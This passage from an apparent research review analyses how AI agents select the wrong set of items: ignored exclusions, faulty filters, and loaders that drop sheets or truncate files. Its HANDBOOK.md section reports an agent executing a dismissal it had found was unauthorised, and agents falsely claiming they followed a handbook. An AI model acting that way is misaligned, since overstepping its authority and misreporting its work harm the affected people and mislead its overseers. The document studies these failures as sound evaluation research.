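Several other failures were scope errors in the strict sense. After correcting a wrong guess at a table's name, Granite 4 Small sometimes dropped the condition that limited the orders to one region and totalled all regions. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes took "South" to include the separate regions "Southeast" and "Southwest". When a task asked about a company that wasn't in the database, the correct result was 0, but DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes used a company with a similar name or removed the company condition.

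The missing-company error was easy to reduce. In another version of the task, the instructions told the agent to inspect the database's structure first and to answer 0 if the company was absent. DeepSeek V3.1's success rate over eight sets of 30 runs rose from 52.9% to 87.5%, partly because inspecting the structure stopped the agent from guessing column names. Most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the new instructions didn't cover.

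These tasks specified what to include, such as one region or one company, so KAMI doesn't measure how often agents ignore an explicit exclusion. But an agent that ignores "only the North region" uses data it should have left out, as does one that ignores "not the appendices", so the same distractions plausibly cause both errors.

### Exclusion criteria in clinical trials

Clinical trials depend on explicit exclusions, such as a rule against enrolling patients who take a certain drug. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of language models to match patients to trials. It formally defines the task so that a patient who meets any exclusion criterion is ineligible, however many inclusion criteria they meet, so overlooking a single exclusion can put an ineligible patient in the trial.

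This gets harder as the number of criteria grows. Suppose a trial has ten criteria and a model judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right for only about 60% of patients (0.95 to the tenth power). A system that Ghosh and colleagues cite showed a similar drop when tested on six stroke trials. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91 for single criteria but 0.81 for whole trials.

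People make these mistakes too. In another study in the survey, a system screening patients for a single trial was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for trained staff without a medical licence. Neither study reports exclusion and inclusion criteria separately, so the figures don't show whether models make more mistakes on exclusions.

### Rules far from the request

At work, an exclusion is often in a document that the request barely mentions, among hundreds of other rules. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) presents 65 tasks built around this situation, set in ten invented companies. A typical request is to handle the day's unread emails according to the company handbook, which is 20 to 124 pages long. Each task changes some of the handbook's names, thresholds or deadlines, so an agent can't rely on a version it has seen before. The agent has 82 tools for files,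 email, chat and similar services, and makes about 30 tool calls per run on average.

Scripts check the outcome against 824 criteria, 232 of which forbid something. In one task, the agent must schedule exit interviews for the departing employees who need one. The calendar starts with 283 events and must end with exactly 286, so the agent fails if it schedules an interview for a fourth person or misses one of the three required.

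A run passes only if it meets every criterion. The team tested 30 configurations of 20 models, and the best, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of its runs. The best configuration from any other developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%. Many runs failed by a single criterion. When the team allowed one miss per run, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 21.9% to about 46%. A run can fail because the model neglected a duty or because it broke a prohibition, so the pass rates don't measure how often models ignore exclusions.

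In one task, the handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but a vice president who is neither of them emails an order to dismiss someone at once. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the team examined. In one run, it did so after searching for written authorisation from the two people and finding none. In another task, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had approved a $7,500 item. The approver was the junior analyst who had incurred the expense, but the model mistook him for the finance controller in its reasoning and cleared the item.

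In nearly every failed run, the agent confidently reported that it had followed the handbook. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on an expired lab result without opening the lab report, then claimed strict compliance. A final line such as "appendices excluded" is therefore poor evidence that an agent excluded them.

Panavas and colleagues believe that a rule loses influence as the number of steps and competing messages increases. That may be right, but they didn't test the same task with a shorter handbook or with the rule closer to the action. Their results show that agents break rules stated in long documents, but they don't show that the length is the cause.

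### Misread, lost or overridden

An agent that ignores an exclusion may have misread the negation, lost track of the instruction during the run, or overridden it because a fuller answer seemed more helpful.

Misreading explains the search failures well, but it explains agents' failures less well. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, separated the wanted part of a request from the excluded part well enough to cut unwanted results by more than half. A current agent very probably interprets "excluding the appendices" correctly. The greater risk, which none of the three explanations covers, is that the agent passes the whole sentence to a search tool that doesn't.

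In some of the KAMI runs, the agent seems to have lost the instruction. Granite 4 Small dropped the region and Llama 4 Maverick abandoned the given path after errors or new tool output. HANDBOOK.md gives less support to this explanation, at least in its literal form. The software almost never had to shorten the context, and failing agents quoted the handbook and cited the sections they claimed to have followed. They still had access to the rules, although a rule may have had little influence when they acted.

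GPT-5.5's dismissal is the clearest case of overriding, because the agent checked the condition, saw that it wasn't met and went ahead. But it was obeying a more recent order, not trying to give a fuller answer. DeepSeek V3.1's substitute companies are closer to misplaced helpfulness, which is how Roig explains them. However, the original task included no instructions for handling a missing company, so the model was filling a gap rather than breaking an exclusion. These studies offer little direct evidence that agents override stated exclusions to be more thorough, though the idea is plausible.

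Controlled changes to the same task could separate the three. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the table-counting agent:

| Change | Misread | Lost | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "excluding the appendices" with "only the body" | Fewer errors | Little change | Little change |
| Repeat the exclusion just before the count | Little change | Fewer errors | Little change |
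| Say in the original request that extra tables make the answer useless | Little change | Little change | Fewer errors |
| Ask the agent what it must leave out | Wrong reply | Missing or vague reply | Correct reply |

The last test is the simplest, but its timing matters. If someone asks the agent about the exclusion after it has answered 23, it can reread the request and reply correctly even if the exclusion had no influence on the count. It would be better to copy the run just before the count and ask the copy. Even then, a correct reply wouldn't show whether the agent overrode the exclusion or knew about it and failed to apply it.

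Neither Roig nor Panavas and colleagues report asking this question, since they analyzed records of finished runs. The closest things to controlled tests are the searches with and without the exclusion clause and the extra instructions in KAMI. The searches concern the search tool, not the agent. The KAMI instructions changed two things at once, and the rule they added was about missing data rather than what to leave out.

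## When the boundary is turned into the wrong filter

An agent can understand an exclusion, keep it in context, intend to follow it and still count the wrong tables. It has to turn "excluding the appendices" into a rule a program can apply, such as a page range, a condition in a database query or a loop that skips certain sections. That rule may not select the same items as the original instruction.

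Suppose the agent writes a script that counts the report's tables, skipping every section whose heading begins with "Appendix". The script skips the five tables in "Appendix A" but includes the four in the second appendix, which is headed "B. Survey data", so it counts 18 tables instead of 14. Rerunning the script or checking its addition won't reveal the mistake, because the script applied the agent's rule correctly to every section. It will repeat the mistake on every item that fits the pattern, unlike a model that counts by reading, whose mistakes may occur anywhere.

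### TallyMem: choosing the events and counting them

Yang and colleagues studied this translation step most closely. Their system, TallyMem, answers questions about an agent's history, such as how often the agent opened a drawer. It selects events and counts them in separate steps, so a researcher can tell which step went wrong.

The first of the system's three parts is an event ledger, a table with one row for each step in the history. Before any question arrives, a program fills in the mechanical fields, such as the tool and the raw action. A language model then adds what the action was aimed at, whether it succeeded and what it changed. The model must support each outcome with a quotation from the log. If the quotation isn't there, the outcome becomes "unknown", but the row stays in the ledger.

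The second part is a plan, which a language model writes when a question arrives. A plan contains up to four sub-queries, each with a range of steps (I), a selection rule (φ) and an operation (g). The range comes only from limits stated in the question, so "until step 149" becomes steps 0 to 149, and a question without limits covers the whole history. The selection rule searches the ledger's fields for pieces of text, such as "drawer" in the target field. The operation can count, list or group the selected steps, find the first or last one, or arrange them in a timeline.

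The third part, the executor, is an ordinary program that runs the plan over every row in the range. It passes the result to the model that writes the answer, together with the filters it used, the matching step numbers and excerpts from the log.

Qwen3-32B, an open model, was asked how often an agent had performed each type of action in a 150-step history. Given the whole history to read, it got five of the eight counts wrong. With TallyMem, a single sub-query grouped all 150 rows by type, and the model got all eight counts right.

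The executor is exact only in the sense that it gives the right result when the ledger and the plan are right. If the plan selects the wrong events, the executor counts those just as reliably. Yang and colleagues confirmed this with an independently written program that reproduced the matches for each of 1,160 sub-queries.

### A test with known event sets

Most benchmarks supply a reference answer but not the set of items behind it. Yang and colleagues therefore generated 645 questions from 16 templates, covering 66 histories of agents working in simulated homes or on software. For each question, a script extracted the correct answer and the events behind it from the raw logs.

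With Qwen3-32B writing the answers, TallyMem got 93.8% right, while a baseline that gave the same model only excerpts from the log got 82.8%. Much of that gap came from the wording of the questions, because the baseline's simple built-in counter responds to the phrase "how many times". On counts over whole software histories, the baseline scored 97.2% when the question used that phrase and 8.3% when it used "how often". TallyMem scored 97.2% with both wordings, so the 11-point gap depends partly on how many questions used each phrase.

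Yang and colleagues measured how much translation errors lowered accuracy by replacing the model's plans with correct ones written from each template's definition. Accuracy was then 99.2% on the 15 templates whose events the ledger records. With the sixteenth template included, it was 94.9%, only about a point above the score with the model's own plans. Translation errors, which were concentrated in a few templates, therefore lowered accuracy only slightly across the whole test, in which many questions used the same words for actions as the log did.

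In one of these, the question was how many times the agent had modified its most-edited file, and the wording listed create, replace and insert as the commands that count. In 21 of 36 plans, the model also selected "view", which opens a file without changing it. These plans had 100% recall, but precision averaged about 71% across the template. The answering model could see the listed steps and still gave the right count for 12 of the 21. The other nine account for all the errors on this template, where TallyMem scored 75.0%. With the correct plan, it scored 97.2%. The baseline, which doesn't use plans, scored 86.1% because it keeps an index of edits to each file, so the faulty filters made TallyMem less accurate than the baseline here.

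The same extra command did much less harm when the question asked for the *last* modification of the file. Again 21 of 36 plans included "view", but 35 of the 36 answers were right. Finding the last edit in a list is probably easier for the answering model than recounting the whole list.

The sixteenth template failed for a different reason. Its questions were about how many shell commands had ended with a non-zero exit code, which a program returns to signal that something went wrong. The ledger has no field for exit codes, so the plans used the "failure" outcome instead. But the ledger labels some commands with exit code 0 as failures, and some with a non-zero code as successes, such as a text search that found nothing. TallyMem answered 30.6% of these questions correctly, and even the "correct" plan answered only 22.2%, because no filter over this ledger could select commands by exit code.

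### What went wrong in the remaining errors

Yang and colleagues also examined TallyMem's errors on 630 questions from AMA-Bench, an existing benchmark about agent histories. They chose question types that often require combining several events. TallyMem got 214 wrong with Qwen3-32B. In 66 of these cases it had produced no computed result, so the answer was the baseline's. The other 148 had these causes:

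| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The plan did not express the quantity in the reference answer | 51 |
| The plan was right, but rows in the ledger were wrong | 21 |
| The result was sufficient, but the model answered wrongly | 21 |
| The error was in a part of the answer that the result did not cover | 11 |
| The reference answer or the grader was wrong | 42 |
| Unclear | 2 |

Without the last two groups, 104 errors remain. Of these, 51 (49%) are faulty plans, which Yang and colleagues call specification errors. In 36 of the 51, the plan selected the wrong events, and in 11 it used the wrong operation. The 36 are scope errors as defined here, about a third of the 104. Some ledger errors may also be scope errors. If the ledger gives the same web-page element different labels at different steps, a filter for one label misses the steps where the element has another.

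For 26 of the 51 specification errors, the plan's reading of the question was defensible, but the reference answer used a different one. For example, when a question asked which containers the agent had "interacted with" and how their state had changed, the reference listed only opening and closing. The plan also included steps in which the agent had only visited or looked at a container. The paper doesn't report how many of the 26 were among the 36 with the wrong events, so the number of clear-cut scope errors could be as low as 10.

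Yang and colleagues gave the planning model a general rule to use only steps with recorded changes when a question is about changes of state. With this rule, the number of correct answers to the container questions rose from 4 to 12 out of 26. They wrote the rule after looking at these errors, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

One annotator assigned all the labels, following a procedure fixed in advance and recording a reason for each case. The analysis covers one mid-sized open model, and the four other models compared are also open. Stronger models may well write better plans. The system's overall benefit also depends on the questions. On all 2,496 AMA-Bench questions, many of which require only one event to answer, TallyMem scored 71.1% and the baseline 69.8%.

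### Endpoints, partial matches, zeros and blanks

Some wrong filters come from small differences between ordinary language and code. In one AMA-Bench question, the phrase "between Step 6 and Step 9" led to a plan that included both endpoints, while the reference did not. The phrase can cover four, three or two steps, depending on which endpoints count. Programming languages also differ: BETWEEN in SQL includes both ends, while Python's range(6, 9) stops at 8. Dates cause a related problem when a column also stores the time of day. In a condition such as "between 1 January and 31 January", the second date usually means midnight at the start of that day, so the filter drops almost everything from the 31st.

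Partial text matches select too much. TallyMem's filters match text anywhere in a field, so a filter for "drawer 1" also selects "drawer 10". Llama 4 Maverick made a similar mistake in Roig's study when it took "South" to include "Southeast". Requiring an exact match would prevent this, but it would miss entries such as "the drawer 1" or "Drawer 1 (left)".

Filtering on a count can wrongly exclude cases where the count is zero. *LocationReasoner* (Koda, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find suitable business sites from data on shops, parking and population. One request was for zones with fewer than three competitors. Claude 3 Haiku wrote code that selected the competing businesses, counted them by zone and kept the zones with a count below three. A zone without competitors had no rows to count, so it was missing from the counts and the filter couldn't select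 it.

Suppose zones A to E have 0, 1, 2, 4 and 0 competitors. The right answer is A, B, C and E, but this code returns only B and C. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%, and the zones it misses have the least competition. DeepSeek V3 avoided the error by starting every zone at zero before counting.

The benchmark's strictest measure requires the returned set of zones to match the correct set exactly. On 316 requests about Boston, the best model, o4-mini, produced a result for about 90% and the right set for about 70%. For roughly one request in five, it therefore returned a wrong set without a crash to alert the user. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are out of date.

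Koda and colleagues describe other faulty filters. One request was for zones with few competitors *or* a large population, but the code applied the two conditions one after the other, so a zone had to meet both. Gemini 1.5 treated "50 parking spots" as 50 separate car parks. Some models added conditions nobody had asked for. An agent looking for a place to build a shopping mall found the zones with enough parking, then searched for zones that already had a mall.

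Koda and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to "consider edge cases" and not to discard zones early. On 102 hard requests, Gemini 2.5 returned exactly the right set for 50, up from 46, and Gemini 1.5 for 21, up from 20. Gemini 2.5 also completed ten more requests, so its small gain may have come from fewer crashes rather than better filters.

An agent also has to decide how to interpret a filter that selects nothing, since the true count may be zero or the filter may contain a misspelled name. TallyMem's executor treats an empty match as a sign of a faulty plan, so it drops the sub-query and the answering model has to rely on the log excerpts. This caution did little harm in the controlled test, where the intended set was empty for 11 questions and TallyMem got at most one of them wrong.

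A filter meant to exclude certain rows can also drop rows where the field is blank. In SQL, comparing a blank value (a "null") with anything gives "unknown" instead of true or false, and a filter keeps only rows where its condition is true. Suppose a company has 100 invoices, 10 of them cancelled and 5 with no status. If invoices without a status count as live, a request to total everything except cancelled invoices should cover 90. The obvious filter, status <> 'cancelled', selects only 85. *UniQL* (2026), a benchmark that tests database queries in several dialects of SQL, groups mistakes with nulls and boundary cases with missing or unnecessary conditions.

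### Why another attempt may give the same wrong set

A common way to catch a model's mistakes is to ask several times and take the most frequent answer. This removes occasional random mistakes but reinforces a habitual misreading. If a model writes the right filter 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, the majority of five attempts is right about 94% of the time. If it writes the right filter only 20% of the time, the majority is right about 6% of the time.

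Yang and colleagues tried this with TallyMem by generating five plans for each question and keeping a result only if at least three plans produced it. The system answered 414 of the 630 questions correctly, compared with 416 for a single plan. The five plans tended to repeat the same wrong choice of events. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports the same weakness in database queries. On simple questions, the samples often agreed on the same wrong query, which gave false confidence. Separately checking whether the query's computation matched the question predicted correctness better for almost every type of query.

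Giving the model more freedom didn't help either. Yang and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write ordinary Python programs instead of plans, with access to the ledger and the full log. The programs scored 62.1% on the 630 questions, compared with 66.0% for TallyMem, and 86.2% on the controlled test, compared with 93.8%. The 36 programs written for questions about exit codes could have found the codes in the full log, but none of them searched it. Some searched the ledger's short quotations, and the others counted "failure" outcomes instead, as the plans had. The comparison used one model and one style of prompt, so it doesn't show that free-form code is worse in general.

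Selecting the wrong data also leads to errors when a different model writes the answer. Four other models received the same computed results as Qwen3-32B. They answered correctly in 39.3% of the cases where Qwen3-32B had misused a good result, but in only 18.1% of the cases where the plan was at fault. Another model's answer is therefore a limited check if it starts from the same filtered data.

### Wrong place or wrong rows

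Database research has long sorted the errors in queries by type, but the types don't line up neatly with scope errors. A query names the tables it reads, joins them by matching their rows on a shared value, and keeps the rows that meet its conditions. Suppose the task is to total the sales department's invoices for 2026:

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong table | The query reads purchase orders | Every row is of the wrong kind |
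| Wrong column | It adds up the tax instead of the amount due | The rows are right, but the total measures something else |
| Wrong join | It links each invoice to every contact in the department | Invoices count several times |
| Wrong condition | It has no condition on the year | Invoices from other years enter the total |

The last fault is a plain scope error. A wrong join can also be a scope error, because it may repeat rows or drop rows that have no match. A wrong column changes the set of rows only if the query uses it in a condition.

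In 2024, finding the right tables and columns was a large part of the problem. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the 632 tasks in *Spider 2.0* from real business databases, and their best agent solved 21.3% of them. They sorted the errors in a random sample of 300 examples. Faulty analysis, such as misused functions or badly planned calculations, made up 35.5%, wrong tables or columns 27.6%, and wrong joins 8.3%. Wrongly defined conditions were a separate type. If the types don't overlap, these conditions, syntax errors, misread documents and overlong prompts together account for at most 28.6%.

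A more recent analysis, *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), had very different results. It used 1,066 real user questions from one company's logs. Most of the questions depend on internal rules, such as how the company defines a reporting period. The team gave each of 982 failures by Qwen 3.6 Max one main label. Wrong filters accounted for 54.6%, and a wrong data scope, such as the wrong period or business unit, for another 14.4%. Wrong aggregation accounted for 10.0%, and less common errors, including joins, made up the remaining 21.1%. By this count, about two failures in three involved the wrong rows, although some of the "wrong filter" cases used the wrong column.

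Finding the right column was probably easier in Liao and colleagues' study than in Spider 2.0. They used 15 groups of tables with about 100 columns each, while a Spider 2.0 database has more than 700 columns on average. They also describe their error analysis as diagnostic, because it covers a single model. Their results therefore don't show that models have learned to find the right tables and now fail only on filters.

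It is also unclear how many of the 982 failures were mistakes in translation. Each model answered the questions with and without the company's documents, and 982 doesn't match the number of failures implied by any of Qwen's reported scores, so some of the failures may have come from runs without the documents. In those runs, the model had no way of knowing many of the rules, and its failures to apply them would belong with unstated boundaries.

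Other recent studies give mixed results. In *MCI-SQL* (2026), most errors arose when the model wrote the query, often because it misunderstood the business logic and set the wrong conditions. *DIVER* (2026) found join errors and wrong filter values equally common, at 14.4% each, in a sample of 154 questions. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, the number of joins barely affected accuracy, and arithmetic was among the strongest predictors of error. The share of each error type seems to depend heavily on the databases and on how each team defines its categories.

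Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes an example of such an error. A user asked a data agent for the hospital readmission rate of "MA members" with heart failure, meaning people on Medicare Advantage plans. The agent filtered on the plan type "Medicare", which also covers Original Medicare, a separate group of patients under different rules. The query ran without errors and returned a plausible rate, and a clinical reviewer noticed the problem only days later. Thoughtworks names neither the client nor the system, so the example illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is.

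Giving an agent the relevant rule doesn't ensure that it writes the right query. On a sample of 212 questions, Liao and colleagues compared human experts with Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only the question and the database structure, the experts got 33.5% right and the agent 6.1%. When both also received short notes stating the business rules for each question, the experts got 84.0% right and the agent 20.3%. These scores include every kind of error, but missing information can't explain all of the agent's remaining failures, since the experts did much better with the same notes.

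## When reading tools change what the agent sees

Even a correct filter selects the wrong set if some of the data never reached it. An agent rarely works on a file exactly as it is stored on disk. Software opens the file, converts it and passes on part of the result, often before the model has done any reasoning about the request. Each stage can move the boundary, as in the report with 14 body tables and 9 appendix tables:

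| Stage | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Decodes the file into characters, cells and images | A table pasted in as a picture yields no text |
| Table or text | Arranges the content in rows or running text | The heading of an appendix becomes an ordinary line |
| Selection | Picks a worksheet, some pages or some search results | It skips the chapter with the last three tables |
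| Truncation | Cuts whatever exceeds a size limit | The end of the report is missing |

Let V be the items that survive all four stages. Whatever range I the agent means to search, its operation covers only

{x in I ∩ V : φ(x) = 1}

The rule φ can test only the features that the software kept. "Lies in an appendix" is a usable test only if the extracted text still shows where the appendices start.

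### When everything looks like an ordinary row

A PDF records which characters to draw and where to draw them on the page. A person can see where Appendix A starts because its heading is large and begins a new page. Plain text extraction keeps the words "Appendix A" but loses their size and position. The same words probably also appear in the table of contents and in sentences such as "see Appendix A". A script that cuts the text at the first "Appendix A" would then stop in the table of contents and find no tables. If the agent then stops looking for the boundary and counts every table, it gets 23 again.

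Some PDFs contain bookmarks or tags that mark the headings, and a good parser can use them. Page images also preserve the layout. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's API sends vision-capable models both the text and an image of each page of a PDF. From a Word or PowerPoint file, it extracts only the text, without embedded images or charts. A model can therefore miss a table in the Word version of a report that it would see in the PDF, if the table was inserted as an image.

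Spreadsheets mix records with rows that summarise them. Suppose a sheet lists January invoices for $40 and $60 with a subtotal of $100, February invoices for $50, $70 and $80 with a subtotal of $200, and a grand total of $300. Bold type sets the totals apart on screen, but after loading they are three more rows with an amount. Adding up the column gives $900 instead of $300. Treating every row as an invoice gives a count of eight instead of five, with a precision of 5/8 and full recall. The word "Subtotal" may remain in another column, but it helps only if the filter looks for it. Alhena, a software vendor, tells customers to keep totals and subtotals out of the tables its loader reads.

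Long tables in PDFs cause a similar problem because they often repeat their header row on every page. A parser may treat the part on each page as a separate table, or join the parts and leave the repeated headers in as records.

Search tools can create duplicates of their own. They usually cut documents into short passages, called chunks, before indexing them. By default, file search in OpenAI's older Assistants API uses 800-token chunks that overlap by 400 tokens, so almost every sentence is in two chunks. An agent that counts clauses chunk by chunk can count the same clause twice.

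### Sheets, rows and pages that never arrive

Many agents open spreadsheets with pandas, a Python library for working with tables. By default, its function for Excel files loads only the first worksheet, and nothing in the resulting table shows that others exist. This matters for most real workbooks, judging by the 58 assembled for a benchmark of workplace questions in *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026). All but six have more than one worksheet, and the median is four.

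DuckDB, a database program that can query Excel files directly, also reads the first sheet by default. Unless the caller gives a cell range, it stops at the first empty row. If a blank row separates January from February in the invoice sheet, DuckDB returns two invoices and one subtotal, which add up to $200. The returned rows have a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/5, so a single default produces both over-inclusion and under-inclusion.

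Loaders also drop information other than cell values. Garre and colleagues point out that pandas data frames keep a workbook's values but lose its formats, comments and drawings. In 21 of their 70 tasks, the answer depends on layout or on features of this kind. In some, a strikethrough or a fill colour marks records that need different treatment. An agent can therefore omit an item that belongs in the set because a comment was lost, or include a withdrawn record because its strikethrough was lost.

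Tools also differ in how they handle hidden data. A person looking at a filtered sheet doesn't see the hidden rows, but pandas reads them along with the rest. Alhena's loader skips hidden sheets in Google Sheets. "Everything in the file" can therefore refer to three different sets of data, depending on whether a person, pandas or Alhena's loader is reading it.

Size limits also remove data. When a developer passes a spreadsheet directly to a model through OpenAI's API, the software parses at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. If a sheet has 1,400 invoices, a total based on those rows includes at most 71% of them. For totals and other detailed calculations, OpenAI recommends a different tool that lets the model run commands on the file.

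OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a limit of 110,000 tokens for long text documents. If one document is longer, its first 110,000 tokens go into the model's context and the rest is available only through search. If several documents together exceed the limit, each gets a share. With ten contracts of 22,000 tokens each, the formula gives every contract 11,000 tokens, so the model reads only the first half of each. If it then counts the contracts that contain a clause usually found near the end, the count could be far too low. OpenAI warns that these details may change.

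Search can recover the missing text, but only if the query finds it. By default, the Assistants API adds at most 20 chunks to the context, or 16,000 tokens, about 25 pages. That is enough to find the notice period in one lease, but it may not be enough to count how many of 300 contracts expire this year. If 60 do, a single search finds at most 20 of them, because 20 chunks can come from at most 20 contracts. The newer Responses API lets developers lower the number of results, which OpenAI says may reduce the quality of answers. The ChatGPT Enterprise guide advises users who need every state's HR policies to ask about the states one by one, which replaces a single search across all states with a separate search for each.

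### Limits with and without a notice

A limit does less harm if the agent knows about it. In Claude Code, when a file is too long to read whole, the agent gets the first page with a "PARTIAL view" notice that shows how much was read and how to continue. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists several other limits. The agent reads PDFs of more than ten pages in ranges of up to 20 pages. A search for files by name returns at most 100 files, with a flag if there were more. If the agent counts those 100 files and ignores the flag, the mistake is the agent's, because it had the information to avoid it.

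Other limits are easier to miss. Claude Code's search through file contents skips files that the project's version-control software is set to ignore, while its search by file name includes them. Developers often set the software to ignore large data files, so the agent could find a data file by name, search the folder's contents, and wrongly conclude that the file doesn't contain a term. By default, the content search also matches only within a single line, so it misses a phrase split by a line break.

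Two older faults in the same tool, which Anthropic has since fixed, gave agents a plausible result with no sign that anything was missing. Before version 2.1.208, a search returned "No files found" when the program couldn't process the search pattern, even if the text was there. In counting mode, when a limit shortened the list of files, the total covered only the files listed.

### GDP.xlsx: whole workbooks and good tools

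The agents in GDP.xlsx had much better tools than a loader that reads one sheet. Professionals in 13 fields wrote the 70 tasks, each a question about a single file, phrased as they might ask a colleague. The 58 workbooks and 12 CSV (plain-text table) files hold 2.18 million populated cells. In 58 of the tasks, the request doesn't contain the word "tab" or "sheet", so the agent usually has to work out where to look.

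An agent had up to an hour and could use a terminal, Python, the office program LibreOffice and software for reading text in images. It passed only if its written answer met every criterion on an expert's list. In 39 tasks, the criteria required a complete set with nothing extra.

Garre and colleagues tested 20 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, five times on every task. Gemini 4 Argon passed the most attempts, 38.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 29.1%. The median pass rate was 19.3%.

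These results don't give the rate of scope errors. The professionals started from work in which models had already failed, so the tasks are probably harder than ordinary spreadsheet work. Many also require calculations or a particular output format, and an attempt can select the right items and still fail on either. The paper describes four failed attempts in detail, one on each of the three public tasks and one on a task that remains private. These cases illustrate what can go wrong but are too few to estimate how often it happens.

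The rent forecast is the clearest scope error. The request asked for a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks", a break being a right to end the lease early. Nine tenancies qualified. Muse Spark 1.3 listed the six with discounts about to end and left out three that qualified only because the tenant could break the lease. Those three were on a separate tab called BreakClauses, where a filter hid one of them. Precision was 6/6 and recall 6/9. The answer alone isn't enough to tell whether, in the notation, I is too narrow because the agent never read that tab, or φ is wrong because the agent applied only half of the "or" condition.

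GPT-6 Astra's answer was even less complete for the data dictionary, a list of the codes used on a set of medical forms. The task was to find the codes that capture patients who hadn't left home in over four weeks, had arthritis, or both. GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight housebound codes, all with the right values, so precision was 3/3 and recall 3/8. It also didn't mention that one form had no arthritis field. All eight codes were in the same dictionary, so a skipped worksheet or a lost picture probably doesn't explain the missing codes.

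In the equipment register, the user wanted the location and number of a power cabinet. The right number appeared only in a diagram pasted onto a worksheet. Gemini 3.8 Flash named a different cabinet, one listed in the cells. This is the case where a loader that reads only cell values would certainly have hidden the answer.

Missing a tab can also cause over-inclusion, as happened with the certification tracker. GPT-6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main status sheet. Another tab recorded who was handling each pending certification, and under the applicable rule, that information excluded one of the two. The agent missed it and stated that the workbook didn't contain it.

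In these four cases, models that could view images could have used their tools to get all the missing evidence. Garre and colleagues note that a few lines of Python can list every tab, comment, filter and embedded image in a workbook. But the paper doesn't report which commands the agents ran, so a default loader may still have affected what some of them looked at first.

### Footnotes and amendments in PDFs

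A companion benchmark, *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), tests 17 models without tools on 100 questions from ten professions, each with its original PDF. The models received the files through their developers' own interfaces, so the scores reflect how each company processes PDFs as well as how well its model reasons.

In July 2026, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 30.7% of the questions fully correctly, while three models got only 2%. A later leaderboard, Surge AI's *GDP.pdf*, has GPT-6.1 Sol first with 35%. The team kept a question only if at least two leading models failed it in an important way, so these scores too are weak evidence about ordinary work.

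One question asked for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. The dates were in a table several pages long, but a footnote changed Mastercard's date, which took it out of the first five. Most models never used the footnote. A list made without it includes Mastercard in place of the correct company, so precision and recall are both 4/5, although a comparison of wording would rate the list as nearly perfect.

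An amendment at the end of a document can similarly change the scope boundary by taking earlier text out of force. In old scanned deeds, models quoted sections that an amendment had already replaced. In an insurance question, they stopped at the clause granting coverage and never reached the exclusions that decided the answer. The insurance question requires a judgement about one case, so it is only related to a scope error over a set, but the model makes the same mistake of stopping at the first relevant passage.

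The study gives no separate failure rate for section boundaries, so it can't show how often a model mistakes an appendix for part of the body. Garre and colleagues found that a document's length was a poor predictor of difficulty, and several of the hardest questions concerned a single table or figure, which suggests that truncation doesn't explain every failure. They doubt that longer context windows alone would solve the problem and recommend page formats that preserve structure, with footnotes and amendments treated as content.

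### Silent assumptions about layout

An agent can receive the whole file and still misread how it is organised. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, by Chen and Arifuzzaman, describes a file of the companies in the S&P 500 share index. Each row covers one date and lists all the companies' ticker symbols in a single cell, separated by commas. A model that expected one column per company kept rewriting its code until it ran out of attempts, so the failure was obvious. The paper also considers a hypothetical case in which the model takes only the first symbol in each row. The result would be a normal-looking table for one company instead of about 500, with full precision but a recall of about 0.2%.

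Their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, tests whether agents notice and report such hazards while preparing data. Its 33 task variants are grouped into ten families, each with its own dataset and hazards. In each family, one version of the request mentions no specific hazard, and the others usually point to one. A script checks the output data against known correct values and separately searches the agent's written answer for a warning. An agent can therefore get credit for correct data without giving a warning, and vice versa.

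Several of the hazards are close to scope errors, such as dropping a data source without notice or covering only part of the requested data. Others involve units or output format. The main results combine all of these hazards, so they measure how well agents report data problems in general.

The two strongest models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, almost always mentioned that a unit needed converting. Sonnet missed this in 0 of 19 cases and Haiku in 1 of 19. But when the data's format differed from the one its documentation described, Sonnet failed to mention the mismatch in 18 of 19 cases and Haiku in all 18. An agent that trusts the documentation could then easily read the wrong field, though the study doesn't report how often this led to a wrong set of items.

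Chen and Arifuzzaman then gave Haiku a fixed routine. Before starting, Haiku wrote down the goals, the likely input files and the topics the answer should cover. After it finished, a separate step checked the answer and could send it back. With the routine, Haiku reported 90% of the hazards, up from 74%, and its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. Sonnet scored 0.82 without the routine.

The plan accounted for 57% of the score gain, and checking and retrying for only 6%. Another 48% came from accepting answers that Haiku had wrapped in an extra layer of formatting, which is unrelated to noticing hazards. Losses on other tasks bring the total back to about 100%. The routine didn't help the two weaker models tested, so the paper's conclusion that silent failure depends largely on what the agent is asked to do rests on one model.

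### Knowing when the set is complete

Garre and colleagues suggest that three explicit steps would target all four spreadsheet failures. The agent should list every tab and embedded object before answering, compare the answer with each condition in the request, and scan for every entry that fits. They didn't test this. One way to test it would be to give the same tasks to agents with and without these instructions.

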